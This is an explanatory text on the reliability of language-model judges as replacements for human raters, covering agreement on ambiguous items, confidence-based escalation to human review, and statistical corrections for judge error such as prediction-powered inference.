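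*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also supports this. Three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether it applied rules strictly or weighed practical consequences. Each question offered two opposing answers and "Unknown/Hard to Say". Any two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time. Ten models agreed most with the annotators on the same five questions where the annotators agreed most with each other.

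All ten models chose "Hard to Say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three had answered differently. The design explains only part of this. With three options, three different answers must include one "Hard to Say", so a model that picks it matches one of the annotators. But the models still had to distinguish the hard questions from the others.

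For most of the models, the most common mismatch was answering "Hard to Say" where a person had taken a side, which is a mild error. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, however, it was giving the opposite answer to the person's.

The legal and emotion studies are compatible, because models can be more uncertain on average about divisive items even when their uncertainty is a poor guide to any single item. Nakamura and colleagues' result also depends on differences among 13 models, which may be more informative than repeated answers from one model.

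### How well another person does

Neither side's figures are very informative without a human comparison. A 66% match rate could be poor or excellent, depending on how often another person would match on the same texts. For texts on which two students agreed, we can use the published agreement rates to estimate how often the third agreed too. Where the two split on a yes-or-no question, the third must match exactly one of them, so the average human match rate is always 50%.

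| Texts | Tasks | Another person matches | Models match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other two students agree | More reliable | about 92% | 89% |
| Other two students agree | Less reliable | about 81% | 81% |
| Other two students split | More reliable | 50% | 66% |
| Other two students split | Less reliable | 50% | 65% |

The first two rows support Nakamura and colleagues, because the models did nearly as well as a person or equally well, even though the average included one weak model. But the students had no training or practice round, so a trained team might have been harder to match.

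The models' apparent lead of about 15 points over people in the last two rows comes from how the texts were selected. The "split" group contains the texts on which the two students disagreed, which fixes the human score at 50%. The selection did not depend on the models' answers, so it did not hold down their scores.

He and colleagues showed that the same illusion arises when a person takes the model's place. GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat people at rating the content of code summaries on which the human raters disagreed. He and colleagues then treated one human rater as the "judge" and used the other two to pick out the disputed summaries. That rater also appeared to beat people, with a lead in alpha of 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with GPT-4-turbo's 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

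The choice of human score also affects how well a model appears to agree with people. On commit messages whose explanations divided the raters, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 against the panel's median rating, compared with 0.40 among individual raters. But a median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than one person's rating. When He and colleagues scored each person against the median of the other five, people reached 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

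A fair test of Nakamura and colleagues' claim about ambiguous texts would need a fourth student to compare with the models. If 78% of people would give the more common answer to such a text, two people would match about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), the same rate at which the models matched the third student. So the models may well be as good as people on these texts. But a judge that always gave the majority's answer would also match 66% of the time on texts where people divide 66 to 34. The match rate therefore can't show whether the models reproduce people's disagreement or just give the majority's answer.

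Simulated raters also make many errors on items that people find clear, which ambiguity can't explain. On code summaries whose content all three human raters scored the same, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas of only 0.52 to 0.68. People score a perfect 1 on such items by definition, which overstates their ability. To avoid this, He and colleagues had five raters decide which commit messages were clear and tested the sixth, who reached 0.93 when rating how well the messages described the change and 0.76 when rating how well they explained it. GPT-4 still did significantly worse than the sixth rater on both.

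An overall score can hide this kind of error even when it is compared with a human's. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge model to classify, in four categories, what happened to a chatbot's claim after a user disputed it. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, and the kappa between two experts was 0.54, so the judge looked nearly as good as a person. But when the two experts agreed, the judge gave their answer only 44.9% of the time. That figure rose to 85.2% when the categories were reduced to whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, so the judge's errors were mostly about fine distinctions. At most 100 responses had labels from both experts, so these percentages are rough.

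Human raters sometimes agree very closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. If a judge model's ratings differ substantially from those of people who agree that closely, the model's ratings are almost certainly wrong.

Overall, the evidence suggests that ambiguity explains much of the drop in agreement on borderline items, and that recent models can answer well-defined yes-or-no questions about as well as a careful person. But ambiguity doesn't excuse all of a model's mismatches with human raters, because some occur on items where people have no doubt. Even a model that agrees with individual raters as well as they agree with one another can produce the wrong share of "unsafe" ratings.

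### Checking borderline items

The first step is to check whether the question itself is causing the disagreement. A few people should rate a small random sample, compare the items on which they differ, and rewrite any unclear rule. They shouldn't settle the remaining doubts with an arbitrary rule. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a rule such as "code every unclear text as 'no'" may raise agreement while making the labels less valid. If older users call the pill reply unsafe because they have more to lose, their disagreement with other raters is a finding that clearer wording shouldn't remove.

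Next, the team reports results separately for each level of human disagreement. The people whose ratings sort the items should not also set the human standard, or the illusion described above will return. For yes-or-no ratings, this takes at least four people per item: two to sort, one to serve as the target, and one to compare with the judge. Six are better, because three can sort and three can score, and the team can then reassign the roles and repeat the calculation. A study of commit messages by He and colleagues used this design and averaged the results over all 20 ways of dividing the six.

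To check borderline cases, researchers could have six people rate each of 400 randomly drawn chatbot replies. They would use the first three people's ratings to sort the replies into clear and borderline cases. They would use the other three to measure how often two people agree, and how often the simulated rater agrees with a person.

| First three raters | Replies | Two people match | Judge matches a person | Gap |
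|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 300 | 92% | 91% | −1 point |
| Split | 100 | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Total | 400 | 84% | 79.5% | −4.5 points |

The judge passes if the team allows a gap of five points overall, but fails if the team also applies that limit to the split replies separately. As with the margin in a replacement test, the team should set both limits in advance, and the second should be stricter where a mistake could cause harm. The team also needs enough split replies, since 100 can reveal a large shortfall but not a small one.

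Even a separate pass mark doesn't catch a judge that ignores the minority. Suppose 28% of people would call each of the split replies unsafe, which is consistent with two people matching 60% of the time. A judge that always returned "safe" would then match a person 72% of the time and pass easily. The judge in the table returned "unsafe" too often instead. To match people only 45% of the time, it must have done so for about 61% of the replies.

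The team should therefore compare label distributions as well as top labels, starting with the total share of "unsafe" ratings among the split replies. If individual replies matter, it should also ask the model what percentage of people would call each one unsafe, and compare those estimates with the actual percentages from human raters. Ni and colleagues recommend using two measures, because either one can mislead on its own.

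- The average distance between the model's percentage and people's shows how far off the estimates are.
- The correlation between the variance of the model's predicted labels and the variance of people's shows whether the model picks out the divisive items. For a predicted share *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%.

If 20% of people call a reply unsafe and the model predicts 80%, the variances are identical, and only the distance between the two percentages shows that the model got the majority view wrong. A model that guesses roughly the same percentage for every reply may have a small average distance and still not help find the divisive ones. A second panel of people provides the standard for both measures, since two small panels rarely give exactly the same percentages.

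Where people and the model have ticked every reasonable answer, the team can compare how often each answer appears in their response sets. If it has only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues found that the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* often worked best among the usual measures, provided the human shares come first:

divergence = sum over all answers of human share × log(human share ÷ judge's share)

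This penalises a judge heavily for almost never giving an answer that many people choose. The penalty becomes infinite if the judge never gives that answer, so analysts usually add a small amount to every answer's share.

Teams that compare many judges may want one number for each. Human-Ceiling Agreement, from He and colleagues, is 0 for a rater that scores at random (using each score as often as people do) and 1 for a rater that is as close to people as they are to one another. Each item's weight is the average distance between random scores and people's scores, minus the average distance among people's scores. If all five scores on a scale are equally common and three people rate an item 5, 5 and 5, its weight is 2. If they rate it 1, 3 and 5, their scores are further from one another than random scores are from theirs, so the weight is 0.

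The score is therefore useful for ranking judges on clear items but not for checking them on borderline ones. In ratings of how well commit messages explained a change, the disputed half of the messages carried only 17% of the weight, and the most disputed code summaries carried almost none. He and colleagues advise reporting the score alongside the results for each level of agreement, claiming that a judge can replace people only at the levels where it has proved reliable, and keeping human review for disputed items.

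## Sending uncertain cases to people

Reserving human review for disputed items is difficult because a team learns that people disagree about an item only after several of them have rated it. Simulated raters are supposed to avoid that expense. *Escalation* instead uses the model's own uncertainty to decide which items go to a human rater. If the model's confidence in a rating reaches a chosen threshold, the team accepts the rating. Otherwise, the team asks a person, or first tries a stronger model and asks a person only if that model's confidence is also too low. Schools can use the same rule to send essays to human markers.

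Raising the confidence threshold usually reduces wrong ratings but gives people more work. The team has to decide how to measure confidence and where to set the threshold.

### Signals of uncertainty

A confidence signal is useful for escalation if it tends to be lower on wrong ratings than on right ones. It doesn't have to be accurate as a probability, because the team can use human ratings to find out how often the model is wrong at each confidence level. Researchers often measure how well a signal separates right ratings from wrong ones with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct rating has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower value means confidence tends to be higher on errors.

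The easiest signal to collect is the confidence a model states when asked, but it can be nearly useless. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave GPT-5.6 Terra descriptions of 500 three-sided dice with known biases and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. With no information about the die, average confidence was 91 out of 100. When the description revealed only that the die was weighted, confidence fell to 0.4, although the predictions were about as far off as before. With a detailed description, the predictions were almost perfect, but confidence was only 15. Escalating the least confident predictions worked no better than choosing at random. Dice are an unusual test for a judge model, but stated confidence also failed to track errors on 3,113 sentence pairs that people had labelled, where it averaged above 90.

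The probability a model assigns to its answer takes no extra computation to obtain, but many commercial models don't provide it. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that it exceeds 0.999 when judges return their verdicts in a structured format, which makes it too uniform to rank cases by uncertainty. On three Qwen models its AUROC was 0.32 to 0.49, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so sending people the low-probability cases would have given them the wrong items. VERDI checks how well the judge's written reasoning supports its verdict, and its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.80 on GPT-5.4-mini without any extra runs.

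Another option is to run the model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating LLM Judges* that ten runs worked best, though they took about ten times as much computation. They compared this method with stated confidence and with a *probe*, a small statistical model that uses the judge's internal activations to predict whether its verdict is right. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy when two judges predicted which answer people preferred.

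| Signal | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 12 points | 19 points |
| Ten repeated runs | 23 points | 8 points |
| Probe | 5 points | 8 points |

Repeated runs helped with Qwen but made matters worse with Llama, so a team has to test them on its own judge. They can also miss errors, because a model that makes the same mistake ten times looks certain. Probes need labelled training data and access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with most commercial models. They were also too cautious on an easy benchmark, where they would send people items that the judge had rated correctly.

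*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) rewords the question instead of repeating it. Human experts check that each rewording keeps the original meaning, and the judge answers every version. If eight of ten versions produce "safe", the score is 0.8. The score can reveal that a verdict depends on phrasing, but it can't reveal a mistake the judge makes on every version.

A team can also have several models rate each item and send any item they disagree on to people. In Kohli's test of nine models, this rule would have sent 681 of 1,000 items to people. Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people, so ordinary material would need fewer escalations. But reviewing 681 items is a lot of human work when the unanimous items still had a 9% error rate.

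### How "Trust or Escalate" works

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee. The method was designed for judges that choose the better of two answers.

1. The judge sees a few examples of one person's past choices, then gives a probability that each new answer is the better one. It repeats this with examples from other people, usually five in all. These runs are the *simulated annotators*.
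2. The team averages the probabilities. If the five runs give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.7.
3. People rate a *calibration set*, a random sample of the material the judge will handle. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500 items.
4. The team starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the accepted verdicts differ from the human majority.
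5. From that count it calculates an upper bound, the highest error rate that is still plausible given the size of the sample.
6. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops when the bound exceeds the error rate it is willing to tolerate. The last threshold that passed is the one it uses.

The fixed order in the last step matters because a team that tried every threshold and kept the most convenient one would have many chances to pass by luck.

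The team chooses the guarantee's tolerated error rate and confidence level. If these are 15% and 90%, there is at least a 90% chance that the procedure yields a threshold at which the judge agrees with people on at least 85% of accepted items. The guarantee applies to new items from the same source as the calibration set, and it covers the accepted items as a group, so it doesn't give the chance that any particular rating is right. "People" here means the majority, or a single rater where the data had only one, so the guarantee protects minority views no better than a replacement test does.

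The 2024 results come from models that are now obsolete, but they show why the upper bound is needed. On chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement and used a *cascade*, in which cheap models rated the items they could and passed the rest to GPT-4. The cascade accepted 63% of items and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they used GPT-4 and relied on the observed error rate instead of the upper bound, they accepted a similar share of items but met the target in only 54% of splits.

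Simulated annotators also separated GPT-4's errors from its correct answers better than its raw probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.64 on one dataset. However, using prompt examples with randomly assigned choices reached 0.71, so most of the gain seems to come from varying the prompt and little from imitating particular people.

Later methods extend this approach. *SCOPE* (2026) corrects for a judge's bias toward one of the two answers when measuring uncertainty, so the team can accept more verdicts at the same error level. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles choices among several answers by first narrowing them to a shortlist. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence, and the item goes to a person only if the judge is still uncertain. Such a search would suit the medical question in the missed-pill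 reply.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has 1,000 chatbot replies to label as safe or unsafe. It wants 90% confidence that the error rate on accepted ratings is at most 8%. People first rate a calibration set of 250 other replies from the same source.

| Threshold | Accepted, of 250 | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% | 6.1% |
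| 0.80 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.70 | 230 | 18 | 7.8% | 10.6% |

The upper bound for the third row is the error rate *R* at which a sample of 200 would contain 10 or fewer errors only 10% of the time:

P(10 or fewer errors in 200, given *R*) = 0.10, so *R* = 7.6%

The team chooses 0.80. The observed rate at 0.70 is also below 8%, but the bound shows that the true rate could easily be higher.

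At 0.80 the judge accepted 80% of the calibration set, so it should accept about 800 of the 1,000 new replies and leave 200 for people. About 40 of the accepted labels will be wrong if the 5% error rate holds, and about 61 if the true rate is at its upper bound. If people also check a random 80 of the accepted replies, they will rate 530 items for the first batch, including the calibration set. They will rate 280 for each later batch, as long as the judge, the prompt and the kind of material stay the same.

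Greater certainty requires more human work. At 95% confidence, the bound for the 0.80 threshold rises to 8.3%, which is over the limit. The team would have to raise the threshold to 0.90 and send people about 400 replies instead of 200.

Adding a stronger model between the judge and the people could save some of that work, but it needs testing too. Only 50 of the 250 calibration items fall below the 0.80 threshold and would reach the stronger model. If it accepted 25 of those and got every one right, the upper bound on its error rate would still be 8.8%. A team that wants to apply the same 8% limit to it needs a larger calibration set.

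Human ratings help more with some uncertain items than with others. A few ratings can show how people would rate a reply when the judge can't predict it, but more ratings add little when people are split and the judge has predicted that split correctly. Lail built a model to separate these two cases and used it to choose a tenth of the sentence pairs for extra human labels. This removed 83% more error than choosing the pairs with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest human labels worked about as well, so that simpler rule is the better starting point. Whichever rule is used, a borderline item should go to several people.

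### Reliability scores for single items

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, proposed a risk score for each decision by a panel of judge models in October 2026. It requires no human labels and combines three signals:

- **Ambiguity (*U*):** the panel's pooled preference is close to even.
- **Mismatch (*C*):** a model's probability is itself uncertain, or conflicts with what the other models' answers predict for it.
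- **Sensitivity (*S*):** the panel's preferences shift when the answers swap places or the scoring instructions change.

Each signal becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, measured against a set of unlabelled items. The score, called SCUR, is then

SCUR = 1 − [(1 − *U*)(1 − *C*)(1 − *S*)]^(1/3)

One extreme signal is enough to produce a high score. In one chatbot comparison, all 17 judges preferred the answer that people had rejected, so counting their votes would not have flagged the item. Ambiguity and mismatch were unremarkable, but sensitivity was at the top of its range, so the score was 0.97 and the item would have gone to a person.

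Ba and colleagues tested the score on five benchmarks. The table compares the panel's error rate on all items with its error rate on the half that each method ranked as safest. The last column shows whichever of four simpler uncertainty measures did best on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | All items | Safest half by SCUR | Safest half by best simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences (Chatbot Arena) | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
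| Invented facts (HaluEval) | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| Following instructions (LLMBar) | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| Mixed prompts (LLMEval²) | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

The score did best on every benchmark, but the gains over simpler measures were modest, and the last two test sets were small. Nearly one in five of the chatbot preferences it ranked safest was still wrong. SCUR ranks items but doesn't estimate how often they are wrong, so a team still needs human ratings to set a threshold. SCUR also requires the models' answer probabilities. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct decision, particularly when the judges share the same bias.

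### Errors that models share

The main weakness of escalation is that nothing triggers a human check when every model makes the same mistake with high confidence and keeps making it when the wording changes. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

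*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a very different kind of judge makes different mistakes. It used two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text, at a small fraction of the cost of an ordinary judge model. The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales and looked at how three ordinary judge models had rated the same items.

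| Decision model | Judge verdicts repeating its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

Checking Jev's confident ratings against one of these judges would therefore have caught almost none of the worst errors. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of them. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, which is another reason to have people rate the items. Of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several human ratings, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed.

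Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated cascades in which a decision model rated items first and passed the ones it was uncertain about to an ordinary judge. On most datasets, a cascade could match the best ordinary judge for less than half the cost. But even with thresholds chosen using the test answers, the cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Passing items to a stronger model mainly saves money, and it can't replace sending them to people.

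*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when judges assessed whether AI agents had called the right software tools in the right order. On hard requests with no reference solution, six judges of very different sizes agreed with a program's scores at rates mostly between 77% and 82%. Averaging all six gave 79.5%, about the same as the best single judge. Part of this limit came from the prompt, which told judges to give full marks by default. Changing that default raised agreement by at most 1 percentage point for the three strongest agents, but by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest.

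The judges also agreed with one another more often without a reference solution (92.6%) than with one (79.1%). Verma and colleagues attribute this to the default marks, not real consensus. A team that escalated only disagreements would have sent people fewer items when the judges had no reference solution.

### Why an average guarantee can fail for rare items

A guarantee for accepted items as a group can hold even when the error rate on one kind of item is high. In the worked example, 40 of the 800 accepted replies might concern medicine doses.

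| Kind of reply | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine doses | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Everything else | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
| All | 800 | 40 | 5% |

The overall error rate is well within the 8% limit, but the judge does no better than chance on replies about doses, which are the most likely to hurt someone. The calibration set would give little sign of this, because only about 10 of its 200 accepted items would concern doses. If replies about doses later grew from 5% to 20% of accepted items, the overall error rate would rise to about 12%, and the guarantee would no longer apply because the mix of replies had changed.

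In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured this failure in three small models answering multiple-choice questions. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting separate thresholds by subject and difficulty removed the observed violations for two of the models on one benchmark, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, the method either declined every question or still exceeded the limit slightly. The models were answering questions rather than rating other systems' answers, but the statistical problem is the same.

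Separate thresholds also require enough human ratings for each kind of item. To show with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 8%, a team needs at least 28 accepted items with no errors. To have that confidence for five groups at once, it needs 47 in each group. Dose replies make up 5% of accepted items, so a random calibration set would need about 560 accepted items to include 28 of them. It's cheaper to sample extra dose replies, or to send all of them to people regardless of the judge's confidence.

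### Checking confident ratings

People must also rate a random share of the items the judge is confident about. Otherwise people rate only uncertain items, and the team can't tell whether the ratings it accepts from the judge are getting worse. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) note that checking mainly low-confidence outputs under-represents confident errors. They recommend grouping outputs by confidence, sampling randomly from each group, and weighting the results by group size.

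How checks are divided among groups affects the error in the estimated accuracy. In a simulation with GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when 200 checks were divided in proportion to group size, and 4.6 points when they were divided equally, because equal division used too many checks on small groups. A team that also wants to examine a rare kind of item should add checks for it on top of the proportional sample.

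*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, combined escalation with such checks. Experts settled the 107 tasks on which two rounds of labelling by language models had disagreed. Reviewers then examined 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the rounds agreed, without seeing the models' labels, which could have swayed them. They found two wrong labels. The sample contained extra tasks from the suspicious categories, and after weighting to correct for this, the estimated error rate was 0.85%, or about 12 tasks. According to the audit, this is not an upper limit, because categories with no errors in the sample may still contain some.

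If the team in the worked example checks just 80 accepted replies and finds 4 errors, the observed rate is 5%, but the upper bound is almost 10%, too high to confirm the 8% limit. Three such batches combined, each with the same result, would lower the bound to about 7.3%. The 80 replies would also include only about four dose replies, so the team needs extra checks on those. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of reply, the team should send that kind to people, because raising the threshold won't catch errors the judge makes with full confidence.

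## Correcting totals and averages with human ratings

Even a well-chosen threshold lets some wrong ratings through, about 40 of the 800 in the worked example. These errors rarely cancel out, so they bias any total or average the team reports, such as the share of replies that are unsafe. The team can estimate the bias by having humans rate a random subset, then subtract it from the reported figure.

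### How rating errors bias a total

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe. A judge model flags 80% of the unsafe replies, which is its *sensitivity*, and passes 95% of the safe ones, which is its *specificity*. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 45 of the 900 safe ones. The estimated unsafe rate is therefore 12.5%, a quarter higher than the true rate, although 93.5% of the judge's ratings are right.

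The total is too high because safe replies are so common that the 45 false alarms outnumber the 20 misses. If 40% of the replies were unsafe, the same judge would report 35%, which is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the unsafe rate at which the two kinds of error balance. For this judge it is 20%, so the judge overstates any lower rate and understates any higher one. The judge also understates improvement. If a developer cut unsafe replies from 40% to 10%, the reported rate would fall by 22.5 points instead of 30.

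Rating more replies only makes the wrong figure look more certain. With 10,000 replies, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the range is 11.9% to 13.1%, which excludes the true rate.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

The reported rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

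true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge above, that is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 ÷ 0.75, or 10%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

A team has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from items that both people and the judge have rated. Suppose people rate a random 400 replies, with these results:

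| | People say "unsafe" | People say "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says "unsafe" | 32 | 18 |
| Judge says "safe" | 8 | 342 |

The sensitivity is 32 ÷ 40 = 80% and the specificity is 342 ÷ 360 = 95%. Both are estimates, and so is the reported rate, so the corrected figure has three sources of error. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)²

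Here *p* is the reported rate on *n* items, *t* is the corrected rate, *a* is the sensitivity and *b* is the specificity. People rated *m*₀ items safe and *m*₁ items unsafe.

The last term is why weak judges are hard to correct. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe replies at the same rate. Dividing by a J of 0.75 multiplies any error in the reported rate by about 1.3, and a J of 0.2 multiplies it by 5. The table shows the effect when the true rate is 10%, the judge rates 10,000 replies and people rate 400.

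| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Reported rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 0.75 | 12.5% | 10% ± 3.3 points |
| 70% | 80% | 0.50 | 25% | 10% ± 8.1 points |
| 60% | 60% | 0.20 | 42% | 10% ± 24.5 points |

The correction removes the bias in every row, but the margin in the last row is so wide that it includes impossible rates below zero.

The method works as intended on real data. Lee and colleagues used it to estimate how often each of six chatbots beat others in human votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and people's votes on a tenth of the comparisons. Across 100 random splits of the data, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

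### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a correction that doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. A team using it averages the simulated ratings over all items, then adds the average difference (human minus simulated) on a random subset that people have also rated.

Coding "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0, the human rating minus the judge's is +1 for the 8 replies the judge missed, −1 for the 18 false alarms and 0 for the other 374. The average is −10 ÷ 400, or −2.5 points. If the judge flagged 12.5% of a further 10,000 replies, the estimate is

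12.5% − 2.5% = 10%

Its standard error depends on how much the judge's ratings vary and how much the differences vary:

√(0.109 ÷ 10,000 + 0.0644 ÷ 400) = 0.0131

That gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points. Nearly all of it comes from the 400 human-rated replies, so having the judge rate a million more replies would hardly reduce it.

The 400 human ratings also give an unbiased estimate by themselves, since people called 40 of the 400 replies unsafe. What the judge can add is precision, and it doesn't always do so. *PPI++* (2023) notes that the original method can give wider intervals than human ratings alone when the simulated ratings are poor. It introduces a weight, λ, that controls how much the simulated ratings count:

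estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the subset)

With λ = 0 the team ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it uses the original method. The best λ for this example is about 0.59.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's ratings, uncorrected | 12.5% | 0.6 points |
| 400 human ratings alone | 10% | 2.9 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 10% | 3.3 points |
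| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | 2.6 points |
| The same, with the best λ | 10% | 2.2 points |

Correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity does worse here than ignoring the judge. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples this correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also show that, for yes-or-no ratings, prediction-powered inference with the best λ is as precise as any such method can be.

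These methods correct the estimated share of unsafe replies, but they don't correct the judge's labels on individual replies. The judge flags 1,250 of 10,000 replies, including about 450 that are safe, and misses 200 that are unsafe. A team can publish the corrected estimate that 10% of replies are unsafe, but a moderator who deletes every flagged reply will still make about 650 mistakes.

### When the human-rated subset is not representative

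Prediction-powered inference requires the human-rated items to be a random sample of the material. The items that a team escalates to people already have human ratings, but they are not a random sample. Suppose a judge estimates that 12.5% of replies are unsafe, and the team escalates the fifth of replies that the judge is uncertain about. The judge overstates the unsafe rate by 10 points on those replies but by only about 0.6 points on the rest, so its overall bias is about 2.5 points and the true rate is about 10%. A team that used only the escalated replies for the correction would subtract 10 points and report an unsafe rate of 2.5%.

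The team can include escalated items in the correction if people also rate a random sample of the items the simulated rater was confident about, and the team weights each group by its share of the material.

Old human ratings can also mislead. Suppose people rated their 400 replies last month, and the true unsafe rate has since doubled to 20%. The judge now labels 20% of replies unsafe, because its misses and false alarms cancel out at this rate. Subtracting last month's 2.5 points would wrongly lower the estimate to 17.5%. The correction by sensitivity and specificity gives the true rate, (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 20%. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction because it remains valid when the share of unsafe replies changes, provided the judge is still as good at recognising both safe and unsafe replies.

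That condition often fails when the judge rates a different model's answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected ratings put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

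Using separate calibration data for each model with the tuned version of prediction-powered inference restored the right order. This still overstated Gemma's lead, at 14.9 points, so no correction fully made up for such a weak judge. On mathematics questions, J was more similar for the two models, and the difference could have been chance. Even so, using shared error rates made a near tie look like an 8.9-point deficit for Gemma. A team should therefore collect human ratings for each model it compares.

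Error rates can also differ between types of items within one model's output, such as between replies about medicine doses and other replies. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of the correction that allows for this.

Some teams try to remove one known bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers, without measuring the judge's errors against people. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that adjusting for length helped pick the best answers on a benchmark where length was unrelated to quality. The same adjustment did harm on a set of news summaries, where length correlated with human scores at 0.79, because it also removed a real sign of quality. A team needs human ratings to tell whether length is related to quality in its own data.

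### How many human ratings a judge can save

In the worked example, the best method makes 400 human ratings as informative as about 720 would be without a judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it rates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human ratings needed by more than half.

The saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between human and simulated ratings. However many items the judge rates, the human ratings count for at most this many times their number:

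1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is wrong on 10% of them. In a favourable case, the judge catches every wrong answer and all its errors are false alarms. It then marks 20% of the answers wrong, and half of those are actually correct. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is 0.44, so each human rating counts as 1.8 ratings. Dorner and colleagues prove that the squared correlation can't exceed 0.5 for any judge that errs at least as often as the model, so with such a judge each human rating counts as at most two.

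High agreement between a simulated judge and people doesn't guarantee that a team will need fewer human ratings. If 5% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, a judge that flags a random 5% agrees with people 90.5% of the time. It also reports the right total, but its flags are unrelated to which replies are unsafe, so the team needs as many human ratings as it would without the judge.

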